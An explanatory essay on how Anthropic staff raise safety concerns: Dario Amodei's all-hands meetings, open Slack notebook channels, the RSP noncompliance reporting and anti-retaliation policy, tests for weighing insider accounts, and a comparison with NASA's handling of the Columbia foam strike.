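# Internal communication at Anthropic and insider accounts of its safety culture

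## The company, its growth and how to weigh an insider's account

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It develops the Claude family of AI models and listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its leaders say that staff can challenge them openly and that safety comes first. These claims matter outside the company because the people who build a new model are best placed to notice its dangers, and the public mostly learns what they think at second hand. The question is whether employees can raise safety concerns, and whether anyone acts on them, while headcount and revenue multiply.

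Seven former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), Dario Amodei, now chief executive, left OpenAI with six colleagues over disagreements about AI safety. He had been a vice president of research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, had been vice president of safety and policy. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) similarly reports that the founders feared OpenAI under Sam Altman was not on a path to develop AI safely. Several former employees told Nolan, for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Altman and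 Dario Amodei played a part.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally obliged to balance profit against a stated public purpose. An independent body elects most of its board. A majority of the seven co-founders directs a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

The company's main written commitment on safety is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a published set of rules that requires stricter safeguards and assessments as its models grow more capable. An executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees the policy and by default investigates reports that somebody broke it. The rules change over time. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safeguards were adequate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported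 in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* that the company gave competitive pressure and a lack of regulation as its reasons. Whether an insider is right that the company broke or kept its policy therefore depends partly on which version was in force at the time.

### Headcount and revenue

Anthropic has usually published its revenue as a "run rate", which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) explained as an annualised projection, typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Because the company is growing so fast, its run rate is far higher than its revenue over the past year. Its revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, while its run rate at the end of that year was about $9 billion.

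Some critics doubted these figures, which came from the company itself. Willison answered that they appeared in fundraising announcements, where lying to investors would be securities fraud. The share prospectus later allowed a rough check. Anthropic reported revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Annualized, that is about $46 billion and $68 billion, which fits well with the run rate of over $47 billion that Anthropic (2026) announced in May and the figure of over $65 billion for the end of July. The July figure rests on a single Reuters source, cited in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*.

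For 2025, the revenue figures come from Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025), and the starting headcount comes from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which took it from the prospectus.

| Date | Employees | Annualised revenue | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn of 2024 to 2025 | about 940 | about $1 billion | IBTimes UK (employees); Reuters (revenue) |
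| August 2025 | – | over $5 billion | Reuters |
| 30 September 2025 | about 2,000 (calculated from later growth) | – | Financial Express |
| End of 2025 | – | about $9 billion | Willison, quoting the company |
| February 2026 | about 2,500 | $14 billion | Quiroz-Gutierrez (employees); Willison, quoting the company (revenue) |
| 6 April 2026 | – | over $30 billion | Willison, quoting the company |
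| May 2026 | – | over $47 billion | Anthropic |
| End of July 2026 | – | over $65 billion | Free Press Journal, from an unnamed source |
| 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | about $68 billion (third quarter times four) | Financial Express |
| November 2026 | more than 5,000 | – | Nolan |

If the February figure is right, at least 2,800 of the 5,300 people employed in September 2026, more than half, had joined within about seven months. More than four in five had joined since the end of 2024. An employee with a worry may well know the person who decides on a launch in a company of 940, but she probably needs a procedure for raising it in a company of 5,300.

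Acting on a worry has also become more expensive. Weekly revenue was about $20 million at the start of 2025 and about $1.3 billion by the autumn of 2026. A delayed launch would lose only part of that, since older models would keep selling, but that part is much larger than it was.

Each piece of work also gets less human attention. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing. Someone who would once have noticed a shortcut while writing the code has to catch it in review, and may miss it.

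### Four questions inside "safety culture"

Safety culture means the habits that decide whether people in an organisation report dangers and whether their reports change decisions. People use the phrase loosely, and a good deal of the disagreement about Anthropic comes from running together four things:

1. Can an employee voice a concern?
2. Does the concern reach someone who can decide?
3. Does it change the decision?
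4. Does the person who raised it suffer for it?

An all-staff meeting where the chief executive takes questions is good evidence that people can voice concerns, at least the kind they would raise in front of colleagues, but it is no evidence that anyone acts on them.

Whether a concern reaches a decision-maker depends on how the company is structured. Anthropic's co-founders have the deciding vote on many matters, so anyone concerned about a choice they favour has to persuade them or go to the board.

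Outsiders will find it hardest to establish whether a concern changed a decision. A leader may listen carefully and rightly conclude that the worried employee is mistaken, so an unchanged decision proves little by itself. A dated record of the concern, the answer and the reasons would help, but companies seldom publish one.

Retaliation is harm done to an employee for raising a concern. A dismissal is visible, but if a manager quietly leaves someone off the next project, even the employee may never be sure why.

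The answers can differ for the same person. One researcher might speak freely and get a warm reply but change nothing, while another might force a delay and then see her career stall.

### Research on speaking up at work

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) distinguished two responses to decline in a firm or a state. Members or customers can exit, by quitting or going to a competitor, or they can use voice, by pressing for change from within. He doubted that exit alone could always put an organisation right. Jeremy Adelman's *Listen Closely*, a review of the book fifty years on, begins with General James Mattis, who served two years as Donald Trump's defence secretary despite profound disagreements and then resigned. His resignation made headlines, but most of what a dissenter says in private before resigning leaves no public trace. The same is true in companies,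 so anyone judging one from the outside will see nearly all of the loud exits and very little of the voice.

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that powerful forces in many organisations cause employees to withhold information about possible problems. They treated this silence as a property of the whole organisation more than of a few timid individuals. *Sounds of Silence*, their shorter account of the same work, says that people keep quiet when they believe either that speaking up brings trouble or that it makes no difference. It cites an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. Of the working MBA students Morrison and Milliken interviewed, 85% had at some time felt unable to speak up about a concern.

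*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) also reports the 85% figure, from interviews with 40 full-time employees in various industries, according to the summary in the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. The two figures probably come from the same interviews and should count as one finding. The researchers also argue that silence can be sensible for an employee who expects a manager to react badly, even though it deprives the organisation of the means to correct its errors.

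Forty interviews are too few to establish a rate for any company, and none of these studies looked at an AI developer. But they do support the claim that silence is common in ordinary workplaces, so a lack of complaints from inside Anthropic would be weak evidence that staff have nothing to complain about.

### Six tests for an account

Insider testimony, meaning an account by someone who works or worked at the company, can vary widely in how much weight it deserves. Six tests help to judge this. The examples are invented.

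The first question about an insider's account is whether the speaker saw the events or only heard about them. An engineer who sat in the meeting that fixed a launch date can describe it first-hand, unlike a recruiter who heard about it over lunch. About half of the staff of September 2026 were not there in February, so their praise or blame for how leaders handled the change to the RSP is mostly hearsay. Press descriptions of sources can also hide whether they had first-hand access. Nolan's sources on the company's culture were three former employees and "two people familiar with the company", a phrase that could cover an investor, an adviser or an employee's spouse.

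*Personal stake* is what the speaker gains if others believe the account. A manager who praises the company's openness a month before her shares vest, that is, become her own, has such a stake. At Anthropic the sums are unusually large. Outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June 2026, though holders could exercise only about half of that value, as IBTimes UK reported from the prospectus. Spread evenly over 5,300 people, the total would come to about $18.5 million each, but outsiders don't know the real distribution, and former staff may hold part of it. Eligible holders could transfer up to 10% of their covered securities on the first day of trading and a further 35% after the annual results for 2026, so for some time most of their wealth will rise and fall with the share price. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026)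 predicted thousands of paper millionaires. A personal stake can also favour criticism, for instance when a former employee has a book to sell or a rival organisation to fund, whereas a critic who still owns shares is speaking against his own financial interest.

Outsiders can check an insider's claim only if it is specific. A reporter could begin to investigate "we held the release for nine days in March after a test failed." Vague statements such as "everyone here cares about safety" are often sincere, but they carry little information because staff at a careless company could also make them in good faith.

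*Corroboration* needs independent sources. Two former colleagues who share a flat and tell the same story are closer to one witness than to two. The 85% figure in the silence studies is a small example of this problem, and so is Anthropic's headcount. Several newspapers report 5,300, but they all took the number from one filing.

The more an insider risks by speaking, the more likely the statement is to be sincere. A researcher who criticises a launch under her own name while still working on the product risks her job and her friendships, so she probably means what she says. A current employee who praises the company risks nothing and may benefit at the next review. But sincere people can be wrong, even when they give up a great deal for their beliefs. A resignation over safety, of which Anthropic has had several, is therefore better evidence of how worried the person was than of the danger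 itself.

The last problem is *selection effects*, which distort the picture because the people one hears from differ from the people one doesn't. If 60 of 100 employees answer a survey, the missing 40 may be the ones who fear that a manager could trace their replies. The distortion grows over time as unhappy people leave, because the average contentment of those who remain rises even if nothing in the company has improved. The former employees one hears from are a skewed sample in the other direction, since most people who leave a job quietly never talk to a reporter.

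These criteria can be applied to the founding story. The founders had first-hand access, and they gave up senior jobs, which suggests they were sincere, though they also raised hundreds of millions of dollars quickly. They now have an enormous stake in the story. Together the seven own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, and a reputation for care is part of what they sell. Each has pledged 80% of their own equity to philanthropy, but the pledges are revocable. The former employees who spoke anonymously to Nolan support the safety motive, and some also mention the quarrel with Altman. The evidence here includes no accounts from people who shared the founders' worries but stayed at OpenAI.

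Disagreement over safety was very likely a real motive for leaving, but probably not the only one. The accounts contain much less about what the founders tried before they left. Two of them were vice presidents, so their concerns presumably reached decision-makers.

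## How leaders describe internal communication: all-hands meetings and open Slack channels

Daniela Amodei told students at Stanford's business school that the founders left OpenAI because it felt easier to build the organisation they had in mind somewhere else (McDowell, 2026). The founders and their managers describe two main ways for staff at Anthropic to disagree with the founders. One is a regular meeting at which Dario Amodei speaks to everyone, and the other is open channels on Slack, the chat system where staff do much of their daily talking.

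### The Dario Vision Quest

The meeting has a joke name, the Dario Vision Quest, or DVQ. Amodei didn't choose the name and tried to fight it because he thought it sounded as if he were going off to smoke peyote. He described the routine to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He brings a three- or four-page document and speaks for an hour on three or four topics, which might be the models in training, the products, the rest of the industry or geopolitics as it bears on AI. He tells staff what he and the other leaders think, then answers questions. A "large fraction" of the company attends, in person or remotely.

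Accounts differ on how often the all-hands meeting happens. A 2025 Wired profile called it monthly. Amodei told Patel that he does it every two weeks, and the word "biweekly" in Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article comes from the same interview. Two later reports have their own sources. The Information described two meetings a month in a profile available in Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). The Washington Post wrote "twice-monthly" in November, in a passage that appears in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). So in 2026 the meeting happened about every two weeks. It may have become more frequent as the company grew, which would fit Amodei's reasons for holding it, or Wired may have had the interval wrong. None of these accounts mentions a change.

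His reason is the company's size. He told Patel that with 2,500 people he could no longer follow the training of every model or the building of every product, or explain the company's strategy person by person. Talking to everyone at once avoids "passing things down the chain six levels deep". This is a good argument for how leaders send messages to staff, but staff also need to raise safety concerns with leaders, and they can do that in the DVQ only by asking questions.

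Amodei did not say whether staff ask their questions aloud or in writing, whether they give their names, or whether anyone selects the questions beforehand. If he took ten questions at each DVQ, 26 times a year, and nobody asked twice, 260 people a year would get to ask one. That would have been more than a quarter of the staff at the start of 2025, but it is about one in twenty of those who worked there in September 2026. The DVQ can still give a leader some sense of the general mood, but it can't be how most individual worries reach him.

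Amodei estimated that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure that the culture is good, and the meeting is only part of that. In a sixty-hour week, 40% would be 24 hours. The DVQ takes up half an hour of that on average, plus the time he needs to write the document. The rest presumably goes into writing on Slack, hiring and conversations, but he gave no breakdown and nobody outside the company can check the figure. Quiroz-Gutierrez published the estimate in February and again in October in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* (2026), which reports that the headcount has risen to 3,500. Both articles rely on the same remark to Patel, so they don't make the estimate more reliable.

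He told Patel that in a good culture, people like working at Anthropic, think of themselves as one team and trust that their colleagues are there for the right reasons. He contrasted this with other AI companies, which he did not name, where he said people fight and backstab one another. He wanted employees to agree on the mission and debate how best to accomplish it. That leaves room for someone who thinks Anthropic should test a model for another month, but it is less clear that it leaves room for an employee who has come to think the company should not be training the model at all, because she disagrees with the mission itself.

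The Post's reporters spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the company, several of them current or former employees. They concluded that Amodei's talks and memos had established beliefs that people inside the company treat as obvious, including that AI will inevitably supersede humans. Most of these sources are anonymous, and the claim that people treat these beliefs as obvious is the reporters' judgement. But a shared premise can make dissent difficult even when every leader is friendly, because a dissenter has to reopen a question that her colleagues consider closed.

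### Notebook channels

Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, gave the best first-hand description of the Slack side on Lenny Rachitsky's podcast in April 2026. He said everyone at the company has a "notebook" channel, which works like a private Twitter feed. Employees post what they are working on or thinking about, and colleagues can join, read and reply. Avasare said a member of the growth team can follow researchers' notebooks and spend a lot of time "getting lost" in them. Amodei has a notebook channel too, and told Patel that he comments there a good deal, often in response to questions or to concerns staff raise in internal surveys.

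Avasare illustrated this openness with a story about an all-hands meeting. Someone disagreed with something Amodei had apparently said there and wrote in his notebook channel, in Avasare's paraphrase, "Hey, I didn't appreciate how you said this". A big debate followed. Avasare added that the company encourages people to challenge its leaders publicly, and he thought the practice builds trust.

The story gives a fair idea of how a disagreement runs. An employee hears a claim, skips every manager between herself and the chief executive, and objects in a channel where he and others can read it, and other people join in. At most large companies, a junior employee would have no such place to tell the chief executive that he had put something badly, and probably wouldn't try.

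Avasare did not say what the subject was. It may have been safety, but it could as easily have been politics, pay or a clumsy joke, and his wording suggests that the objector minded the phrasing at least as much as the content. He also did not say who the objector was, even by rank, what happened to that person afterwards, whether Amodei replied, conceded or changed anything, or whether Avasare himself followed the debate or only heard of it. As evidence about safety culture, the story shows that an employee voiced an objection and that it reached Amodei, but not whether the objection changed anything or whether the employee suffered for it.

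Avasare also has reasons to tell the story favorably. He was a current employee speaking on the record about his employer, and his job was to make the product grow. His other praise was sweeping (he had not met "a single person" there who had checked out). His host, Rachitsky, may have a stake as well. The episode's page in Lenny's Newsletter, *Head of Growth (Anthropic): “Claude is growing itself at this point”*, discloses that he "may be an investor in the companies discussed". However, Avasare said he knew nobody at Anthropic when he joined and doubted that it was serious about its mission until he saw it from inside. An objection to the chief executive in the chief executive's own channel is also a more specific claim than "our culture is open", and colleagues who heard the podcast would know if it were invented. The incident very likely happened, but it is a single example that Avasare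 chose to illustrate a virtue.

Ivan Vendrov remembers a similar openness from much earlier, when he held a junior role at Anthropic for part of 2022 and 2023. He left before any of his equity vested, so he has less to gain than the company's leaders from describing it favourably. In an essay that NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* summarises, he recalls that the company once surprised staff with a sushi chef in the office. The next day a co-founder posted on Slack that the evening had made him uncomfortable and that he would have preferred rice and beans. Vendrov also says leaders could take criticism.

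But Vendrov was unhappy. He doubted that the company's work matched its mission, and he could not persuade anybody. "I can't win any of the arguments," he recalled thinking, and he decided he had to develop better ones. He wrote in his journal that he did not feel safe at Anthropic. NDTV mentions the journal entry alongside his stress and his failure to convince colleagues, and reports no threat from anyone. A company can be willing to argue and still miss a warning when the person who is worried is not the best at arguing. This probably happens more often in an office full of very good debaters.

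Vendrov (2026) warns readers not to take *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* as a description of the company. He wrote it from memory and gives the gist of conversations, not the exact words. He also favoured emotional moments, partly because they are easier to remember and partly because telling them does not violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements, so there may be less emotional but more important things he could not tell.

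Avasare said notebooks also let leaders "scale" their beliefs across an organisation that is hiring fast, and prevent "drift". For example, he said that when he posted about the importance of being comfortable leaving money on the table, new engineers on his team read it and saw that Anthropic wanted something different from what they were used to. He also said the growth team gives up gains on its own measures to put safety first and to protect the brand and the quality of the product. A post like his might well help safety, because a new engineer who has read it can point to it when saying that an experiment goes too far. But it is still a manager telling his staff what to think. When leaders call notebooks open, they mean both that anyone can object and that everyone can read what leaders think. So far, there is better evidence for the second.

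### What the founders say about disagreement and trust

At Stanford, a student asked Daniela Amodei, who runs the company day to day, what makes a group of seven co-founders work. She said that relationships matter more than people expect, especially how the founders fight. She and her brother Dario have been "fighting and getting over it" for almost 40 years. She had known two of the others for about 15 years, and two more had been roommates. At OpenAI, either she or Dario had managed each of the other founders, so everyone already knew how to give one another feedback.

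This convincingly explains why the seven founders can disagree safely, but the many staff who joined in the spring of 2026 have no 15-year friendships to fall back on if a blunt message is taken badly. The founders may find it easy to speak up at Anthropic and may overestimate how easy it is for newcomers.

She also said that safety means a "radical responsibility" for the technology, from preventing biological weapons to protecting children who use it. Until recently, she said, safety and sales hardly conflicted, because business customers don't want unreliable models either. She said the models now improve so fast that the two conflict over timing, because customers want a new model immediately and the company needs longer to understand the risks. Her example was the decision to hold back a class of models called Mythos from general release because of what they could do in cyberattacks.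 This account is more useful to an outsider than a general statement that safety comes first, because it suggests where to look. If she is right, an employee's safety concern is tested hardest when it calls for a delay.

Dario Amodei explicitly ties his openness to trust. He told Patel that a leader can be "entirely unfiltered" with people he trusts, and that Anthropic tries to hire such people. By the summer, some reports suggested he had become less confident in his staff. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Just Called His Employees 'A Bunch of Rats'* relays a claim that he had privately worried that growth was attracting people who cared more about money than the mission, and that he had called departing employees "a bunch of rats". Landymore (2026), in Futurism's *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, has a headline that applies the insult to staff in general. The remark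 deserves little weight because it is second-hand and the two outlets disagree about whom he meant. The worry about motives is more believable, since it would be strange for a chief executive who had hired thousands of people in a year, with so much money at stake, never to have it, and it would make him less open with staff.

Anthropic benefits from its reputation for openness. Sukheja, in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*, describes how Amodei uses it. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, Amodei wrote, the rivals become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also lists its "low-ego, truth-seeking environment" among its core advantages in the prospectus for its share sale. Leaders' descriptions of the culture may still be accurate, but they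 also serve to recruit, so readers should treat them with the same skepticism as any recruiter's claims.

### What open channels do well, and what they can't do

The main advantage of an open channel is speed. Suppose Amodei says at a DVQ that a new model passed a certain test, and an engineer knows the test didn't measure what he thinks it did. She can say so in his channel within minutes, and the correction reaches many of the people who heard the mistake. If she had to go through six levels of managers, the correction might take weeks and become vaguer, or never arrive.

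Employees who disagree with a decision can also read why leaders made it, and may learn whether leaders had considered their point. If the chief executive publicly answered a critic politely and changed his mind, everyone who read the exchange would see that speaking up is safe and can work, far more clearly than from any written assurance. But one sarcastic reply from a founder would teach the same readers to keep quiet, and the founder might never know it had happened.

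The first reason not to rely on open Slack channels for criticism is the size of the audience. Thousands of colleagues can read a post in the chief executive's channel, and they may include the author's manager, the head of the team she is criticising and people who will sit on her next promotion panel. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's style with the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, who founded the investment firm Bridgewater Associates and encourages employees to criticise even senior colleagues to their faces. Critics of that approach have said that it could make employees more closed off. That is plausible for employees who are new, unsure and junior, the people one would most want to hear from, even if they would happily mention a doubt to one person over coffee.

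Slack posts also leave a lasting record, unlike spoken remarks, and at Anthropic software processes them. Slack's customer story *Scaling Smarter* describes a channel in which Claude condenses discussions from dozens of others into a daily briefing. Avasare agreed with Rachitsky that the notebooks end up as material for Claude, and according to the episode's summary, he uses an Anthropic tool to detect misalignment between teams in Slack. He seems to mean teams working at cross-purposes, which is an ordinary management concern. But an employee with a half-formed worry might reasonably hesitate to post it where a program could include it in a summary with her name attached.

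Internal records can also become public. In the same customer story, Robin Larson, Anthropic's first IT hire, says that bringing Claude into Slack made the company think hard about eDiscovery, the search of electronic files for evidence in lawsuits. According to the Post, court records have revealed a 2022 memo in which Amodei put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent. Other memos of his have leaked. A listed company has more people who might sue it, so its lawyers have more reason to wish that staff would not write "I think this model is unsafe" in messages that a court could order the company to hand over. I don't know of evidence that anyone at Anthropic has told staff this, but it's ordinary advice in large companies, and it conflicts directly with the notebook.

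Some worries also can't go into an open channel. Larson mentions compartmentalization too, meaning limits on who can see what, and Vendrov calls today's Anthropic a "massive organization with many silos and secrets". Amodei has favoured such limits before. According to The Information, as translated by 凤凰网, he had much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels made private at OpenAI, while that company still encouraged staff to share research openly. There are good safety reasons for such limits, as a discussion of how a model could help someone make a weapon shouldn't be open to the whole company. Notebook channels are therefore least useful for the most dangerous findings, and for those the company depends on small meetings and its formal reporting routes.

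This openness does not extend outside the company. Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese summary of the Post's article, reports a former employee's account of a leak investigation that ended in a dismissal. The leak concerned Amodei's views on funding from the Middle East. Anthropic declined to comment. Most companies would punish a leak, and doing so is different from punishing an objection, but it leaves employees who lose an internal argument with fewer ways to pursue it.

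Finally, Amodei is judging his own company. He told Patel that it had done "an extraordinarily good job, even if not perfect" of holding together and keeping everyone's faith. But he hears from the people who write to him and can't see those who decided against it, so his channel would look about equally lively whether they were few or many. The Information's profile, which draws on investors as well as current and former employees, portrays him as seldom taking advice from outside his inner circle. Some of those investors wanted him to do things he refused to do, such as run a cheerful advertising campaign, and a chief executive who ignores investors doesn't necessarily ignore safety researchers. Still, people who deal with him disagree about how well he listens.

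### NASA's managers and the loss of Columbia

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a useful case because investigators with full access compared what leaders believed about their own openness with what their staff had written at the time. About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit its left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its findings that August in the first volume of its *Report*.

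Engineers had noticed the strike on film the day after launch. A group of them, the Debris Assessment Team, had to assess the damage and wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which military satellites or telescopes might have supplied. The board counted three requests for pictures, all of which failed. Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers responsible for the mission, called off an approach to the Defense Department after asking several people, but not the engineers who wanted the images, whether there was a formal requirement for them.

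The engineers had to assess the damage using a computer model that NASA had not designed for a piece of foam this large. They told a manager that the shuttle would probably return safely, but that this conclusion was very uncertain. He gave the mission managers a brief oral summary that left out most of the uncertainty, and they moved on. The board said the engineers were in an impossible position, because managers expected them to prove there was a danger before they could get the pictures that might prove it.

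Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". In it he mentioned the posters around NASA with the slogan "If it's not safe, say so". He showed a printed copy to a colleague but did not send the email, and later told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. In a television interview that summer he said that he was too low in the organisation and Ham was too high.

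NASA's managers did not think they had silenced anyone. After the accident they said that engineers with safety concerns were obliged to speak up. The board replied that leaders had a corresponding and perhaps greater duty to create ways for engineers to be heard and to learn the reasons for decisions. In *Columbia's Last Flight*, William Langewiesche (2003) writes that an investigator asked Ham how she sought out dissenting opinions. She began to answer that she did so when she heard about them. According to Langewiesche, she had no answer when the investigator pointed out that by their nature she might not hear about them, and asked what techniques she used to find them.

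I think this offers a fairly strong lesson about leaders' testimony. Sincere managers, in an organisation with safety posters on the walls, were wrong about whether they would hear bad news. If an outsider had asked them in early January 2003, they would have answered confidently and honestly. Statements like Dario Amodei's and Avasare's can therefore be sincere and still tell us little about whether the worst news gets through.

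The comparison partly favors Anthropic. Rocha said he didn't send the email because of the chain of command, and the notebook channels exist partly to let people ignore it. If Avasare's story is typical, an Anthropic engineer in Rocha's place would have had a customary way to write to the top and at least one colleague's example to follow. Amodei also has a partial answer to the question that Ham could not answer. He told Patel that the company runs internal surveys and that he writes openly within the company about the concerns that turn up in them. Surveys can reach people who would never post in his channel.

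Open Slack channels would not fix other problems in the Columbia story. They don't settle who has the burden of proof. A researcher who wants another two weeks to find out whether a model is dangerous can still meet a manager who asks her to show the danger first, and Daniela Amodei's remark that the tension is now about time suggests that this argument will come up often. Open channels also don't prevent detail from being lost as information moves up to leaders. Dario Amodei described this risk to Patel, and it resembles the mission managers' decision about the foam. He worries that somebody will come into his office with a half-page memo and give him two minutes to choose between A and B, that he will say B because he has to eat lunch, and that this will turn out to be the most consequential decision of all.

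The parallel has limits. Investigators study disasters, so the Columbia case was bound to contain a warning that went unheard, and there must be many organisations where engineers are just as quiet and no accident has happened. The danger of the foam is also clearer in hindsight than it was then, since foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without killing anyone. The largest difference is that nobody has investigated Anthropic as the board investigated NASA. The board had NASA's emails, recordings of its meetings and the power to question everyone involved, and without that access nobody would know about the message that Rocha never sent.

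## The written rules for reporting a safety concern, and the share prospectus

Nobody at Anthropic has to act on a message in a Slack channel, so the company also has a written policy that lets employees make formal reports, which somebody must then investigate. It updated this policy, the *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy*, in February 2026, the same month it rewrote the RSP.

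Anthropic told outsiders in 2024 that staff could report breaches of the RSP anonymously, but it did not publish the rules until December 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) is an early assessment of them by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies and had campaigned since July 2025 for the companies to publish such rules. AIWI counted Anthropic as the second of six large developers to do so, after OpenAI in October 2024, and the first to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. The claim about pressure is a little generous, because California had enacted SB 53, a law with whistleblower provisions, in September 2025, effective 1 January 2026. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their internal reporting rules, so Anthropic did more than it had to.

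### What the policy provides

The policy applies to suspected breaches of the RSP. Employees and board members can use it, and AIWI thought that research partners and outside evaluators probably could too.

Anthropic allows an employee with a suspicion to begin by talking to someone informally, which is often sensible. But a conversation is not a formal report, and nobody has to investigate it.

She can also email a report, which does oblige the company to investigate, but the recipient will normally know who sent it.

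An employee can also use an anonymous hotline operated by an outside firm, which in December 2025 was NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems to employers. A hotline report triggers an investigation just as an email does. Anthropic guarantees anonymity only for reports made through the hotline, so an employee who emails and asks for discretion is relying on the recipient to keep her name confidential.

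The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) investigates reports by default. In December 2025 that was Jared Kaplan, one of the seven co-founders. Someone who would rather not report to the RSO can choose another senior leader. When AIWI read the policy in December, reports about the RSO's conduct went to the president, Daniela Amodei.

The board of directors receives updates every quarter. If an investigation substantiates a report and finds a material risk, the board must hear of it promptly. Anthropic may also tell the public but is not required to.

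The policy forbids retaliation, which it defines to include leaving someone off projects as well as dismissing them. The wider definition is valuable because few managers who want to punish a critic would fire her the next day. It can still be hard to prove that leaving someone off a project was retaliation, since the manager can say that the project needed someone with different skills.

Anthropic also promises to check whether it is following the policy, through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI called Anthropic the first frontier developer to promise this publicly, and noted that the company had not explained what it would measure.

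### A skipped evaluation

Suppose a researcher on a testing team learns that a new model will go on sale in twelve days. The RSP in force requires a new test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. She finds that the numbers in the results file match the previous model's to the last decimal. Perhaps somebody pasted the wrong table, or nobody ran the test.

She asks the head of testing about it at lunch. If he shows her that another team ran the test on Tuesday, the matter is over in five minutes and a formal investigation would have wasted time. But if he says he thinks another team ran it and promises to check, he has no duty under the policy. Nobody opens a case, the board's next quarterly update doesn't mention the test, and if he forgets, the model goes on sale. The researcher may believe she reported the problem while he believes he never received a report.

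If she emails the RSO instead, he has to investigate. Logs should show when each test ran, so he could probably find out in a day or two whether this one did. If it did not, he has substantiated the report and must judge whether the gap creates a material risk. The board hears at once if he thinks it does. Otherwise, perhaps because the previous model was nowhere near dangerous, the board may not hear until the next quarterly update, when the model could have been on sale for more than two months.

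The hotline triggers the same steps and hides her name, but the details in her report can still help identify her. If only five people can open the results file, a report that describes the file narrows the search to those five. She can leave out the details, but then the investigator has less to check.

Whichever route she takes, the policy requires Anthropic to investigate and inform, but not to hold the model back during the investigation. Twelve days is probably enough for an honest mistake about a test, because the team can run the test. It may not be enough if the researcher thinks the team ran the test badly and a manager disagrees.

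The choice of investigator matters most in the harder cases. The RSO oversees the RSP, so a skipped test may reflect on his own work. Kaplan was also a founder with a very large shareholding, and he would have been investigating something that might delay a product. The reporter can choose someone else, but other senior leaders also own shares. Daniela Amodei, the alternative in December, is a founder and, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the chairperson of the board. The most independent people in the process are the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Those directors will normally learn only what the investigator passes on, and a hurried summary could leave out the researcher's doubts, as the manager's summary left out those of the Columbia engineers.

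AIWI cites two figures on the risk of reporting internally, both from cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. In 75% of the successful cases in 2021, the whistleblower had first reported inside the company, and so had 95% of the people in documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same population, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator. They don't quite, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Some gap would also exist even if most companies behaved well, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. The figures still explain why a lawyer might tell an employee to get advice before using a company hotline, and why Anthropic's promise of anonymity matters.

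### Concerns that are not breaches

The policy's biggest limit is that it covers only breaches of the RSP. An employee who thinks the RSP is too weak, or that Anthropic is building more capable models too fast, has no breach to report, however good her reasons are.

In February 2026, for example, the company dropped its pledge to stop training if safeguards fell short. A researcher who had joined because of that pledge may have thought this the most dangerous decision the company had ever made. But the company had changed the rule, not broken it, so her options were to argue on Slack, ask a question at the DVQ or resign, none of which obliges anyone to investigate. An employee who had seen the company ignore the pledge while it was still in force could have made a formal report.

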